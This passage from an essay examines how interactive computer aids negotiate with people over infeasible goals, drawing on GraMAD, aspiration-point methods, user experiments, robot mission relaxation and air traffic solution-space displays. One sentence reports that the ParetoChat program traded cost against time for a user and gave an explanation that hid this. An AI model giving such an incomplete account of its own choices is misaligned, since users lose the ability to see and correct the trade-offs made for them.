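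These ranges apply to one weight at a time. With two attributes this makes no difference, because one weight determines the other. With five, as in the problems Charny and Sheridan used, changing several weights at once could change the recommendation even if each weight stays within its range.

Similarly, when a person's limits were impossible to meet together, GraMAD showed how far each one would have to be relaxed, on its own, to make the request feasible. For 24 minutes and 50 kWh, the captain could keep the energy limit and allow 16 more minutes, which leads to D, or keep the time limit and allow 40 more kWh, which leads to A. Both statements are correct but misleading. Route B is only one minute and 20 kWh away from the request, but the display leaves it out because reaching it means relaxing both limits at once. Charny and Sheridan mention that relaxing a single limit is sometimes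 not enough. The ferry example shows that even when it is enough, it can be the wrong suggestion, and this problem grows with the number of limits.

The same analysis works for aspiration points. If the captain keeps asking for 50 kWh, the computer offers C for any requested time between 23 and about 35 minutes. The range is wide, but the original request of 24 minutes was close to its lower end. If the captain had asked for 22 minutes, the computer would have offered B, even though few people intend an opening request to be precise to within two minutes.

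### The distance measure contains a preference

So far the computer has measured distance as the largest shortfall, scaled by the range. Other measures are just as easy to defend and give different answers to the same request for 24 minutes and 50 kWh. The table counts only shortfalls, with no credit for doing better than requested.

| Measure of distance | A | B | C | D | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
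| Largest shortfall, scaled by range | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.80 | C |
| Sum of shortfalls, scaled by range | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.80 | B |
| Largest shortfall, unscaled, in hours and kWh | 40 | 20 | 12 | 0.27 | D |
| Largest shortfall, unscaled, in seconds and kWh | 40 | 60 | 420 | 960 | A |

Every route in the Pareto set is the nearest one by some measure. The last two rows show why the attributes need scaling, since a captain's choice of route shouldn't depend on whether time is measured in hours or seconds. The first two rows differ because adding up the shortfalls lets B's near miss on time make up for its larger miss on energy, while looking only at the largest shortfall does not. Whether a good result on one attribute should compensate for a bad one on another depends on what the captain wants, not on facts about the ferry.

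The choice of scale raises the same problem. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki describe three options: the user can supply the units, the computer can divide by the range of each attribute, or it can divide by the gap between the requested value and the best possible one. They recommend the third, which gives an attribute more weight the closer its requested value is to the best possible one. For the ferry, this again gives C, with 1.75 against 2 for B. But if the captain considers 5 minutes about as serious as 20 kWh and supplies those units, the result is B.

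Scaling by range depends on which other routes exist, although it looks the most objective of the three because the computer can do it without asking anyone. Suppose someone adds a high-speed route that takes 10 minutes and uses 200 kWh. The captain would never choose it, but it belongs to the Pareto set, so it stretches the ranges to 30 minutes and 160 kWh. B's largest shortfall is now 20/160 = 0.125 and C's is 7/30 = 0.23, so the computer offers B instead of C, even though neither the captain's wishes nor the two routes have changed.

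Charny and Sheridan acknowledge that no measure of closeness exists unless the person's utility function is known, but their method was meant to avoid using one. Frommann reaches a similar conclusion from the comparison of formulas, and warns against treating the choice as a "neutral numerical post-processing step".

Wierzbicki considered the choice of measure secondary. He argued that an optimisation specialist can choose it for computational convenience, because the user can reach any Pareto solution by moving the aspiration point, whatever the measure. In the ferry example, a captain who wants B can ask for 25 minutes and 70 kWh, and B will then have a shortfall of zero under every measure in the table.

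That defence works for a captain who keeps exploring. It is much weaker for one who satisfices, taking the first acceptable offer, because the measure determines which one that is. If B and C are both acceptable, the captain's crossing depends on a formula that somebody else chose. The method was designed for satisficers, so the measure matters more than Wierzbicki allowed.

In the ParetoChat demonstration, for example, the user asked for a delivery time of around 30 minutes. An option with exactly 30 minutes was available for 100,000 euros, but the program offered 34 minutes for 25,000 euros and told the user that it had looked for a time as close as possible to 30 minutes. Ceyhan explains that the user had earlier asked for a balanced solution. This was probably a good guess, given how the user reacted to a cost of 25,000 euros. Still, the program had weighed money against time on the user's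 behalf, and its explanation hid this.

When a request is infeasible, the computer can no longer deal only with feasibility and leave preferences to the person. To find the nearest feasible solution, it needs information about which departures from the request are worse. That is information about preferences, and either the person or a programmer has to supply it.

One way to learn a person's preferences is to infer them from comparisons. In Barbati and Greco's method, the person compares a few complete options, and a program searches for the weights and reference point that reproduce those comparisons with the least error. Many reference points give the same ranking, so the program can't identify the one the person has in mind, but this hardly matters for choosing the next offer.

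A simpler remedy is to make more than one offer. In Wierzbicki's procedure, the computer also shifts the aspiration point by the distance between the request and the first offer, one attribute at a time, and shows the resulting offers alongside the first. For the ferry, that distance is 0.35 of each range, or 7 minutes and 17.5 kWh. Asking for 17 minutes and 50 kWh gives B, and asking for 24 minutes and 32.5 kWh gives C again. The captain can then compare B and C and decide whether saving 8 kWh is worth six more minutes.

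## What happened when people used such aids?

In 1986, Charny and Sheridan tested GraMAD on two people. They had found hardly any earlier experiments with people using an aid this complex. Most developers tested their aids on a program that simulated the user, with a formula for the user's preferences.

### Two people and six problems

Each subject solved six unrelated problems, each by choosing a route with several stops. In one problem, they planned a free holiday in an invented country, where every city added hotel nights, restaurant meals and theatre tickets, but also hours of queueing and dull political gatherings. In another, they toured time-share flats and sat through sales talks in return for shopping coupons. Every problem had five attributes, and the Pareto sets that Charny and Sheridan list contained between 68 and 104 routes. In three of the problems, the subjects would actually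 receive the coins, sweets or pastries on their chosen route, and would have to do the knee-bends or memorise the poetry that came with them.

The subjects set weights and limits with a mouse, asked for the best route and thought aloud as they worked. Each request for a recommendation counted as one round, and there was no time limit. They used three displays, for two problems each:

- a decision graph, which mapped the stops and showed what each one offered;
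- a set of rotating cubes, each of which plotted the routes on three of the five attributes, so that ten cubes covered every combination;
- a record of saved solutions, which held up to nine earlier recommendations as bar charts.

Both subjects found the decision graph useless, possibly because only the totals for a route mattered in these problems. Subject 1 strongly favoured the cubes and had no use for the record. Subject 2 relied on the record and admitted not fully understanding the cubes. Both wanted all three displays in one system.

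Subject 1 took 17 rounds to plan the holiday. Charny and Sheridan note that subjects took more rounds on problems that interested them, though they left most of the other plots out of the published report because of their length. Surprisingly, the problems with real stakes interested subjects least. Neither subject cared much whether they ended up with 10 or 25 nickels, and in one problem Subject 2 chose the option with no rewards and no chores. Charny and Sheridan found no simple rule that predicted when a subject would decide a solution was good enough.

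At first, both subjects expected the weights to be enough, but they soon began to combine them with limits. Subject 1 used limits to narrow the routes to a small group, then used weights to choose among them. Subject 2 set limits on the unwanted attributes and used weights to increase the wanted ones. Both kept the sensitivity display on. Subject 1 sometimes changed all the weights at once, each within its displayed range, hoping for a different route.

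Two results fit poorly with the idea of negotiation. Subject 1 was upset whenever a request was impossible and found the computer's nearest alternative of little value, although that alternative is the computer's main contribution to the exchange. In some informal trials, Charny and Sheridan removed the weights, so that people could state only an aspiration point. People then had a hard time choosing their next request because they had no way to say how the current offer should change.

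On the time-share tour, Subject 2 cared about a single number, the total value of the coupons divided by the total time spent. A weighted sum of value and time can rank routes differently from this ratio. Suppose one route earns 60 dollars in two hours and another earns 100 dollars in four. The first earns 30 dollars an hour and the second earns 25, so Subject 2 would take the first. A weighted sum that subtracts 30 dollars for each hour also favors the first route, with scores of 0 and −20. If it subtracts 15 dollars for each hour, the scores are 30 and 40, and the second route wins. The weight that is sure to work is the best hourly rate on offer, which nobody can know before seeing the routes.

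One case is enough to show that some people judge options by a criterion missing from the screen, but two subjects are too few to compare displays. Even if half of all users liked the decision graph, two people picked at random would both reject it a quarter of the time. No one solved the same problems without GraMAD, so the experiment gives no evidence that the system led to better choices. Charny and Sheridan chose to work intensively with a few people and concluded only that the system was viable.

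### Forty-nine students choose a computer

*An Aspiration-Level Interactive Model for Multiple Criteria Decision Making* (Lotfi, Stewart and Zionts, 1992) reported a larger test. Its program, AIM, starts by setting the aspiration level for each attribute at the median of the available options. It shows the user what share of the options reaches each level, what share reaches all of them at once, and the next better and next worse levels. It also offers the nearest solution in the Pareto set. A user who asks for too much can therefore see which request is responsible.

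The subjects were 49 MBA students in Buffalo, New York, 47 of whom were included in the analysis. They chose one of 33 washing machines, judged on four attributes, and one of 124 personal computers, judged on five. Each student used both AIM and Expert Choice, a commercial program that derives weights from pairwise comparisons, in varying order. They then made a final choice from a printed list and were free to ignore both programs.

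| | AIM | Expert Choice | Final choice from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who chose a dominated computer | 1 of 47 | 4 of 47 | 10 of 47 |
| Same washing machine as final choice | 26 of 47 | 15 of 47 | – |
| Same computer as final choice | 27 of 47 | 6 of 47 | – |
| Average time, washing machines | 16.1 min | 16.5 min | – |
| Average time, computers | 15.9 min | 21.2 min | – |

A random pick would match the final choice about 3% of the time for washing machines and 1% for computers, so AIM's agreement rate of more than half is high. But the students always made their final choice after using the programs, when they already knew what each one had led them to. Some of the agreement may reflect memory, or reluctance to reconsider an earlier choice.

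AIM also differs from Expert Choice in too many ways for the experiment to isolate the effect of the feasibility feedback. For example, the students' set-up in Expert Choice sorted computer prices into seven bands, which hid price differences within a band. The computers they chose with it cost about $1,400 more on average than their final choices.

The students rated AIM higher on sixteen of twenty questionnaire items. Their ratings did not differ significantly on the other four, including how well the program helped them set their priorities. Lotfi and colleagues were testing their own method, though they hid this from the students.

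### Aspiration points against other ways of asking

Researchers have compared such methods on people since at least 1975, when Wallenius had business students and managers plan production for a fictitious company (*Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization*). Users often disagree about which method is best. In *An experimental evaluation of interactive MCDM methods and the decision making process* (1994), Buchanan had 24 management students solve two problems and compare three methods, and their preferences varied significantly.

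A more recent experiment at the University of Málaga tested Wierzbicki's procedure directly, including the extra offers from shifted aspiration points. The 164 students had to balance economic, social and environmental goals for a country. Aspiration points were used by 56 students. NIMBUS, in which the user marks each attribute of the current offer as one to improve, keep or allow to get worse, was used by 44. The other 64 used E-NAUTILUS, which starts from a poor solution and improves all the attributes together, in a direction the user chooses at each step.

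Aspiration points did worst on most questions. Their users rated satisfaction with their own performance at 4.79 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.49 for NIMBUS and 5.21 for E-NAUTILUS. They also reported the most effort. Sixteen of the 56 aspiration-point users stopped because they could not reach a satisfactory solution or work the method properly, compared with 4 of the 44 NIMBUS users. One aspiration-point user complained of being unable to change the results, much like the ferry captain who changed the request from 24 to 28 minutes and was offered route C again.

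This fits the trouble GraMAD's users had with aspiration points alone. NIMBUS lets people start from the current offer and say what they would give up, which an aspiration point does only indirectly. AIM's good results don't contradict this, because AIM was tested against pairwise comparisons and gave its users much more information about which levels were attainable. In the Málaga comparison, each group used only one method, in a separate session, so some of the difference may come from the groups.

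Pairwise comparisons seem to be unpopular too. Before each GraMAD problem, the subjects practised by choosing between pairs of options. They found this extremely unpleasant, and after about twenty pairs they were losing interest and had tired eyes. This is some evidence for Charny and Sheridan's argument that long questioning would put operators off, though it comes from only two people.

### The starting point

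Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to whatever number or option comes first. In a negotiation, it could give the computer's opening offer too much influence. Buchanan and Corner (1997) tested for this in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, using two methods on a problem with three objectives. In free search, users move among the solutions as they like. In the Zionts–Wallenius method, the computer asks them to compare pairs of options, infers weights from their answers and looks for a better solution.

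The starting point anchored users' final choices in the Zionts–Wallenius method but had no significant effect in free search. Buchanan and Corner suggest that a method's structure affects how strongly it anchors its users. If so, a computer that leads with its own questions poses a greater risk of anchoring than one that responds to requests. The non-significant result doesn't rule out anchoring in free search.

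GraMAD started with all five weights at 20%, and AIM started from the medians. Neither starting point was neutral. The experiments did not vary these defaults, so they could not have detected anchoring.

Asking for preferences in advance does not avoid anchoring. Rezaei (2020), in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, found it among university students in two standard interview methods, SMART and Swing. A decision analyst therefore can't object to negotiation because of anchoring alone. The remedy for both may be to start again from a different point and see whether the answer changes.

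### Measuring success without a right answer

Charny and Sheridan explain why the usual measures of a search algorithm, which are accuracy, speed and number of steps, don't work for an aid like GraMAD. Nobody knows the correct choice from a Pareto set, so the accuracy of a person's choice can't be measured. A short exchange may mean that the aid worked quickly, or that the user disliked it and gave up. In their experiment, a long exchange was often a sign of interest.

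Counting dominated choices has two problems as an objective test. AIM never ranks a dominated option first, so its good score comes partly from the formula and may not reflect better understanding. A dominated choice also may not be a mistake. The one student who chose a dominated computer with AIM chose an IBM, as did two of the four who chose one with Expert Choice. IBM was one of the few names in the data that students could recognise, and a buyer in 1992 could reasonably have paid extra for it. At least nine students who had found an undominated computer with AIM later picked a dominated one from the list. They may have overlooked something or cared about something outside the five attributes.

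Most researchers therefore ask the users. Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, reviewed such comparisons and found that most of the older ones can't be repeated, because the publications leave out details such as the questions asked. Users can also rate a method well in one respect and badly in another. In Málaga, NIMBUS users were the most satisfied with their final solution but also the most frustrated while reaching it. E-NAUTILUS users spent the most time, about 16 minutes compared with 14 for the other two groups, yet were the least likely to feel that they had needed too many rounds.

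The same conflict appears in *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025), in which 12 people tried two ways of steering a design program. Eight preferred giving instructions in ordinary language, but participants generally felt more "in charge" with the other method. If all 12 had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 39% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that people prefer ordinary language.

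Observing what people do avoids some of these problems. In *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (2025), people rearranged a computer-generated screen layout until they were satisfied. The researchers counted how many elements each person moved and measured how far the result was from the nearest solution the computer had found. This works well when people can build the solution they want without help, but the operator of a chemical plant needs the computer because they can't do that.

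The remaining option is to simulate a user whose preferences are known. *Comparing reference point based interactive multiobjective optimization methods* (Chen, Miettinen and colleagues, 2023) proposed an artificial decision maker because extensive tests with people may cost too much. Ceyhan (2026) tested ParetoChat in a similar way, with a language model playing the user and a hidden formula scoring the solutions. ParetoChat needed to generate fewer solutions than the methods it was compared with, but its solutions varied more in quality.

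Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, express the score as a ratio:

(value of the best solution shown to the user) / (value of the best solution available).

A score of 1 means that the user has seen the best solution. The ratio is easy to calculate in a simulation, but with real people, researchers have to assume that each person has a fixed, hidden standard of value and then estimate it. Chen, Truong and colleagues also tested their program, Active-MoSH, on people choosing AI-generated images for magazine covers. They report statistically significant gains in efficiency and in users' confidence, though greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean that users made better choices.

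*Towards Explainable Interactive Multiobjective Optimization* (Misitano, Afsar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that suggests which requirement to loosen. A forestry decision maker found the suggestions helpful but the explanations too wordy. The paper lists how to measure usefulness as an open question.

### Did preferences form, or only come to light?

The case for negotiation depends heavily on the premise that people form preferences during the exchange. Charny and Sheridan wrote that preferences are "shaped during the process of solving the problem", but they asserted this before describing their experiment. In the experiment, they observed that subjects changed their weights and limits from round to round. Someone with fixed preferences would also do this while learning what was available. For example, a ferry captain who asks for 24 minutes and 50 kWh and then accepts 25 minutes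 and 70 kWh may have known all along how much energy a minute was worth.

Even a change in the trade-offs that someone accepts does not prove that their preferences have changed. The subject who wanted the most coupons per hour would expect more coupons for each hour after discovering a route that earned them faster, but would still have the same goal.

The Málaga experiment comes closer to testing the premise. Before seeing the computer's new offers in the first and fourth rounds, students wrote down what they hoped to achieve. Their aims stayed broadly the same, with mostly small adjustments. Yet 99 of the 164 said that some solutions had surprised them. Some, for example, had not expected such high values for the social goal, and others such low ones for the environment. This suggests that they learned what was possible more than they changed what they wanted. The evidence is limited,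 because four rounds is a short exchange and more than a third of the students using NIMBUS or aspiration points stopped before the fourth.

Other findings cast doubt on the idea that people had a complete set of preferences from the start. Management students using a free-search aid on two realistic problems repeatedly made circular choices, like the operator with the three pressure settings, so they had no single utility function for the computer to uncover. But this doesn't show that the exchange formed their preferences, because a stable habit of comparing options one attribute at a time can also produce circular choices.

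Active-MoSH can't help settle the question because it treats each new limit a user sets as an imprecise reading of a fixed true limit. A user who changes their mind therefore looks the same as one who set the earlier limit carelessly.

Anchoring is also open to both interpretations. People who start from different offers and reach different solutions may have come to want different things, or they may have stopped searching too soon. An experimenter could distinguish these by then showing each person the solution that the other group tended to reach. People who had stopped too soon should often switch to it, while those whose preferences had changed should keep their own, although some would do so only out of attachment to a choice they had already made.

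A before-and-after comparison would be simpler, and Charny and Sheridan collected the "before" data. Their subjects compared pairs of options before each problem, and on the decision-graph problems they also guessed the best route before getting the computer's help. Charny and Sheridan do not report how these guesses compared with the final routes, and they did not ask about the same pairs again afterwards. Repeating the pairs would have shown how many answers changed. A second group, given the same pairs twice with a break in between, would have shown how many answers change without the computer.

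## How can a computer tell a person what is possible?

One of GraMAD's two subjects found little value in the nearest alternative that the computer offered when a request was impossible. A single counter-offer doesn't show which requirements clash or what else the person could have had. To explain the clash, scheduling researchers have written programs that find a small set of conflicting requirements and propose the way of loosening them that gives up the least. Air traffic researchers have instead drawn the whole region of workable actions on a screen, so that the controller can pick a point in it.

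### Finding the requirements that clash

Peng Yu and Brian Williams, computer scientists at MIT, worked with ocean scientists whose expeditions usually had too little time for all their experiments. They introduced their method in *Continuously Relaxing Over-Constrained Conditional Temporal Problems through Generalized Conflict Learning and Resolution* (2013). *Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty through Conflict-Directed Relaxation* (Yu, Williams and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account of it.

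In their example, a scientist named Rich has reserved an underwater robot for three hours. He wants it to survey one of two asphalt mounds, scan one of three methane seeps and return to the ship. Suppose he picks mound B and seep Y. With the three legs of the journey added together, the plan has four time limits:

- travel takes at least 81 minutes (30 to the mound, 21 to the seep and 30 back);
- the survey takes at least 45 minutes;
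- the scan takes at least 65 minutes;
- the robot must be back within 180 minutes.

The first three add up to 191 minutes, which is 11 too many. In a plan with hundreds of limits, finding which ones to add is harder than adding them.

The computer does this with a graph in which each event, such as arriving at the mound, is a point. "At most 180 minutes later" becomes an arrow from the earlier event to the later one, with the number 180. "At least 45 minutes later" becomes an arrow from the later event back to the earlier one, with the number −45. Going from the start of the mission to its end, and then back through every stage, gives

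180 − 30 − 65 − 21 − 45 − 30 = −11.

A loop with a negative total is a contradiction, because it means the mission starts 11 minutes before it starts. The Bellman–Ford algorithm is a standard way to find such loops in large graphs.

The limits on the loop form a minimal conflict. They cannot all hold, but dropping any one makes the rest possible. Without a minimum time for the scan, for instance, the remaining stages need only 126 minutes. The explanation can leave out Rich's 60-minute maximum for the survey, because that limit isn't on the loop and changing it wouldn't help. Most of the 17 constraints in his full problem have nothing to do with this failure.

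### The least costly way to make room

The computer treats travel times as fixed. Rich can loosen the other three limits, and he states in advance how much he would mind. Each minute cut from the survey or from the scan at Y costs 1 point. Extending the mission by x minutes costs 0.1x², so a short delay is cheap and a long one is expensive. If the extension provides x of the 11 missing minutes and cuts provide the rest,

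cost = 0.1x² + (11 − x).

The next minute of extension costs roughly 0.2x, while the next minute of cuts always costs 1. It therefore pays to extend the mission until 0.2x = 1, which gives x = 5. The other 6 minutes come off the survey, and the total cost is 2.5 + 6 = 8.5. Relying on the extension alone would cost 12.1, and relying on cuts alone would cost 11. GraMAD's display, which relaxed one limit at a time, would have shown only the two more expensive remedies. (A later passage in the 2017 paper gives a cost of 27.5 for the same conflict. It doesn't fit these figures and appears to come from an earlier version of the example.)

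The program also considers other sites. Rich has given mound B 100 points, seep Y 80 and seep X 73, so B and Y score 180 − 8.5 = 171.5. Going to X instead of Y takes at least 185 minutes, only 5 too many. The relaxation with the smallest penalty takes about 1.7 points off that plan and leaves a score of about 171.3, less than 0.2 of a point below the plan with Y.

To avoid working through every combination, the program always continues with the most promising partial plan. Whenever it finds a conflict, it branches into plans that switch to another site and plans that relax the limits just enough to remove the conflict. It then skips any plan that leaves that conflict unresolved. The first workable plan it reaches is the best one by Rich's figures.

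Rich rejects that plan, and the exchange continues:

| Offer | Survey at B | Second site | Mission length | Score | Rich's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 min | Y, 65 min | 185 min | 171.5 | The mission can't run over |
| 2 | 42.5 min | X, 57.5 min | 180 min | 169.25 | The survey needs at least 44 min |
| 3 | 44 min | Y, 55 min | 180 min | 169 | – |

The third offer returns to Y because the best plan for X would now score 168.8. Both of Rich's replies added information that was missing from his original request. Yu and colleagues expect this, and write that a good resolution usually takes "a considerable amount of negotiation" because users may not have entered all their constraints. Of the systems covered so far, this one comes closest to negotiation as defined at the start, because the computer proposes changes to the goal that nobody asked for and the person answers with new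 information.

It does need a cost for every limit before the exchange begins, which is much of what Charny and Sheridan thought operators couldn't supply. Rich can correct a bad offer by rejecting it, but the first offer depends on numbers he may have made up on the spot. If he had given seep X 74 points instead of 73, the computer would have offered X first.

Sometimes the time limits can't be changed. *Resolving Over-Constrained Conditional Temporal Problems Using Semantically Similar Alternatives* handles such cases in travel planning by adding options similar to the ones the person named. *Generalized Conflict-directed Search for Optimal Ordering Problems* (2021) extends the search for relaxations to plans whose timing depends on other conditions, such as the state of a system.

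The person and the computer can also negotiate over risk. In another of Yu and colleagues' examples, Rich wants to observe a methane seep that becomes active about two hours into the mission, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. He accepts a 5% risk of failure. The computer first proposes a mission of 4 hours and 26 minutes. Rich replies that 4 hours is the maximum, so the computer proposes raising the risk to 20.85%, because a mission that short would miss any activity after 1:25 in the afternoon. He refuses. Its third proposal keeps the 4-hour limit and the 5% risk but cuts the survey from 50 minutes to 24. Few people could have worked out beforehand that cutting 26 minutes of surveying would lower the risk by almost 16 percentage points.

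### How large a plan can the program handle?

Yu and colleagues generated 2,400 test missions for groups of underwater robots and stopped the program after 30 seconds, which they say is usually as long as scientists will wait. The results depended heavily on how the program treated uncertainty.

| Treatment of uncertain travel times | Missions solved, out of 2,400 |
|---|---|
| Every trip takes its average time | 1,589 |
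| Plan must work for a wide range of times, and can adapt along the way | 695 |
| Plan must work for the same range, with a schedule fixed in advance | 430 |
| Plan must stay within a risk limit, and can adapt | 328 |
| Plan must stay within a risk limit, with a fixed schedule | 269 |

The program solved about two thirds of the missions when it ignored uncertainty, and about one in seven or fewer when it calculated the risk. The higher success rate makes the method look better than it is, because the scientists' travel times were uncertain. Yu and colleagues report that the risk version solved most problems with fewer than 200 constraints, a size large enough for a ten-hour survey by several robots.

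They also built 48 problems from timetable data for Boston's Red Line subway. Their program solved 20 within ten minutes, while Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that worked on each problem as a whole, solved 5. On the five that both solved, their program was 4 to 17 times faster. The largest problems it solved had seven trains at two stops or two trains at nine stops, but a full day on the line has nearly 170 trains.

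All these tests measured computation. None had people read an explanation or choose between relaxations, so they don't show whether the explanations help anyone. They may not help with a large plan. One bus schedule with 672 constraints contained 381 conflicts that the program had to resolve. Rich's conflict fits in a sentence, but nobody could take in 381 conflicts, even if a language model put each one into plain words.

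### Narrowing the options in a workshop

A computer can also explain limits one decision at a time, while the person builds the solution. In the 1990s, a French research project designed such a system for a Dassault Aviation workshop that cut aircraft parts from sheet metal. *Constraint-Oriented Cooperative Scheduling for Aircraft Manufacturing* (Esquirol, Lopez and colleagues, 1997) describes the workshop's problem: every night, a program grouped the parts onto metal sheets, and every morning, an operator changed its solution to suit conditions on the shop floor. Each change required another run of the program. The operator made about a hundred decisions a day, subject to thousands of constraints.

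In the new system, the operator placed each order on a sheet, and the computer calculated which options this eliminated for the remaining orders. Suppose two sheets share one cutting machine and each needs two hours. The parts on sheet 1 must be cut between 9:00 and 12:00, and those on sheet 2 between 8:00 and 12:30. If sheet 1 went first, it would finish at 11:00 at the earliest, so sheet 2 could not finish before 13:00, which is too late. Sheet 2 must therefore go first. Sheet 1 has to start by 10:00 to finish on time, so sheet 2 must run from 8:00 to 10:00 and sheet 1 from 10:00 to 12:00.

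Sheet 2 has no time to spare, although it seemed to have two and a half hours. If the operator now tries to add an order that takes 15 minutes to cut, the placement fails and the screen shows the reason. In the Dassault system, the reason might be a missed delivery date, too little space on the sheet or an incompatible class of part. The operator could cancel earlier decisions in any order, not just the latest first, to make options available again.

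This method, called constraint propagation, is better at showing what is impossible than what is possible. Suppose three sheets each need one hour, and all must fit between 8:00 and 10:00. Any two sheets fit, so a rule that compares them in pairs doesn't detect that three hours of cutting can't fit into two. Esquirol and colleagues added rules for groups of tasks, but they note that most software of this type gives up completeness to save time. An option still open on the screen may therefore be impossible.

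Esquirol and colleagues tried their mock-up on a realistic example with 300 parts and 70 orders. An ergonomic evaluation was favourable, but the intended users had not validated the system. The project ended in 1995, and the mock-up went no further because Dassault was reorganising. The mock-up also gave the computer a smaller role than Yu and Williams did, since the operator designed the whole schedule and the computer proposed no change to the requirements.

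### Drawing the whole region

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft at the same height at least 5 nautical miles apart. Researchers at Delft University of Technology, among them Max Mulder, René van Paassen and Clark Borst, have spent more than fifteen years on ways to show controllers every action that maintains this separation. They began with a way to measure how hard a task is. Hermes, Mulder and van Paassen asked people to merge an aircraft into a stream of traffic and rate how complex each problem was. The ratings correlated highly with properties of the "solution space", the set of actions the traffic left open.

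The solution space diagram shows this set on a screen. d'Engelbronner, Mulder and colleagues, in *The Use of the Dynamic Solution Space*, define it as a mapping of the other aircraft's trajectories onto a plane of velocity and heading. Each point in the plane is an instruction for one selected aircraft. The point's direction from the centre gives the heading, and its distance gives the speed. The instructions that the aircraft can carry out form a ring between its slowest and fastest speeds. Each nearby aircraft removes a wedge from this ring.

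The width of the wedge follows from relative motion. Subtract the other aircraft's velocity from that of the selected one. The result is the selected aircraft's velocity as seen from the other, and there will be a conflict if a line in that direction passes within 5 miles of the other aircraft. At a distance of d miles, this happens for every direction within

arcsin(5/d)

of the straight line between them.

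Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at 300 knots, 20 miles apart. To stay 5 miles apart, their relative direction must change by arcsin(5/20), or about 14.5 degrees. If the selected aircraft turns and keeps its speed, the relative direction changes by only half the angle of the turn, because the other aircraft's motion hasn't changed. The other aircraft therefore blocks every heading within 29 degrees on either side of the current one. One minute later, the aircraft are 10 miles apart, the required change is arcsin(5/10), or 30 degrees, and the blocked headings extend 60 degrees to each side.

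A controller can see what is possible from such a diagram without having to ask for anything impossible. The current instruction lies inside a wedge, so there will be a conflict. The nearest clear heading is 29 degrees away, and slowing down won't help because the wedge covers every speed on the current heading. With more aircraft, the wedges overlap and leave only a few gaps, whose size shows how much room is left.

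A version of the idea is already in daily use. According to TU Delft, the control centre in Maastricht introduced LORD, a tool that shows all safe and unsafe actions, in March 2024. The centre's earlier software showed conflicts, and controllers had to think of solutions themselves.

### What happened when people used the displays?

*Design and Evaluation of a Visual Interface* (Bakker, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a display developed with the Dutch air traffic control organisation, LVNL, for a small and busy sector south of Amsterdam's airport, where a controller has to merge arriving aircraft at one point. The display colours places on the map rather than headings and speeds. For each place within a cone ahead of the selected aircraft, the computer calculates when the aircraft would reach the merging point if it flew to that place and then turned straight towards the point.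 A place is red if the aircraft would arrive less than 5 miles from another aircraft, amber if 5 to 7 miles, and green if more than 7 miles ahead. Places that would put it more than 7 miles behind stay uncoloured, to reduce clutter.

When the controller moves the cursor over a red area, the display highlights the aircraft responsible for it. The controller can also try out other speeds in steps of 10 knots before giving any instruction. An arc on the map marks the last place where an aircraft can begin its descent and still reach the required height in time.

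Eight people who had taken a five-day air traffic control course handled four traffic scenarios twice, once with this display and once with a copy of the current radar screen.

| Totals for eight people | Current screen | New display | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that arrived too high | 13 | 1 | In one of four scenarios |
| Times aircraft came too close | 4 | 2 | No |
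| Commands, two easier scenarios | 523 | 536 | No |
| Commands, two harder scenarios | 758 | 725 | No |

The clearest result is that fewer aircraft arrived too high. This probably came from the descent arc, which participants said they understood without extra training, so it is weak evidence for the more ambitious coloured map. The paper's abstract also reports fewer commands in the harder scenarios, but the difference was only 4 or 5% and could easily be due to chance.

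Workload ratings did not change significantly with the display. In one hard scenario, an unexpected aircraft appeared near the edge of the sector, and the researchers had hoped the display would help participants change their plans. Median workload was higher with the display, and participants sent fewer aircraft towards the merging point. Bakker and colleagues suggest that people under that much pressure couldn't take full advantage of the extra information. They add that ratings with the current screen may have been too low, because some participants believed everything was under control when their choices would have led to conflicts after the 12-minute scenario ended.

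Two professional controllers who tried the display beforehand wanted to see part of it in use. One expected to spend less time checking and rechecking whether a situation was developing as planned. Both worried about clutter. They liked the line showing relative motion least and called it "too abstract".

Novices may have fewer habits to overcome. In *Solution-Space-based ATC support for 4DT heterogeneous aircraft-mix control*, novice controllers used two displays, one for routes and one for timing, to redirect traffic around a sudden storm. The displays worked well even with a complex mix of aircraft. Borst, Visser and colleagues turned the solution space diagram into a training aid in *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices*, partly in response to fears that automation will weaken controllers' skills.

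How a display draws the limits also affects what people choose. *How Do Visualization Choices Affect Human Decision-Making?* (Lyu, Borst and colleagues, 2025) compared the solution space diagram with the Highly Interactive Problem Solver, a tool that represents the same conflicts differently. Particularly in light traffic, people using the Problem Solver responded faster, gave fewer commands and left smaller safety margins. Participants rated the diagram more favourably, but their actions varied more when they used it. A computer that shows the whole region doesn't choose a single offer, but someone still has to choose how to draw it, so the computer isn't neutral, just as it isn't when it uses an achievement function.

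The region was drawn partly to make support tools more acceptable to controllers. Klomp, Riegman and colleagues (2019), in *Solution Space Concept*, report that controllers had trouble accepting earlier tools, and they present the display as a remedy because it doesn't impose one solution. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) note that controllers make little operational use of the many algorithms researchers have proposed for directing traffic. They have extended the solution space idea to a program that plans conflict-free paths itself. Whether people will follow a program's specific proposal is a separate question from whether they can read the limits it displays.

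### Many dimensions and little time

A screen has two dimensions, which are only enough to plot the heading and speed of one aircraft. Seven aircraft have fourteen such variables, plus seven more if their altitudes can change. Bakker and colleagues therefore let the controller settle one aircraft at a time. The display can show the next aircraft's options only once the aircraft it must fit in with are flying straight to the merging point, because otherwise there would be "too many degrees of freedom". This suits aircraft that arrive one after another, but the controller can miss a better arrangement that requires moving two aircraft at once.

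GraMAD's rotating cubes had the same problem, since ten attributes would need 120 cubes.

An explanation avoids this problem as long as only a few requirements clash, because its length depends on the number that clash rather than the total. Rich's conflict would still involve the same few limits if he had twenty other dives planned that month. The drawback is that Rich sees only one offer at a time. He learned that Y and X were nearly tied only because his objections happened to move the computer from one to the other and back.

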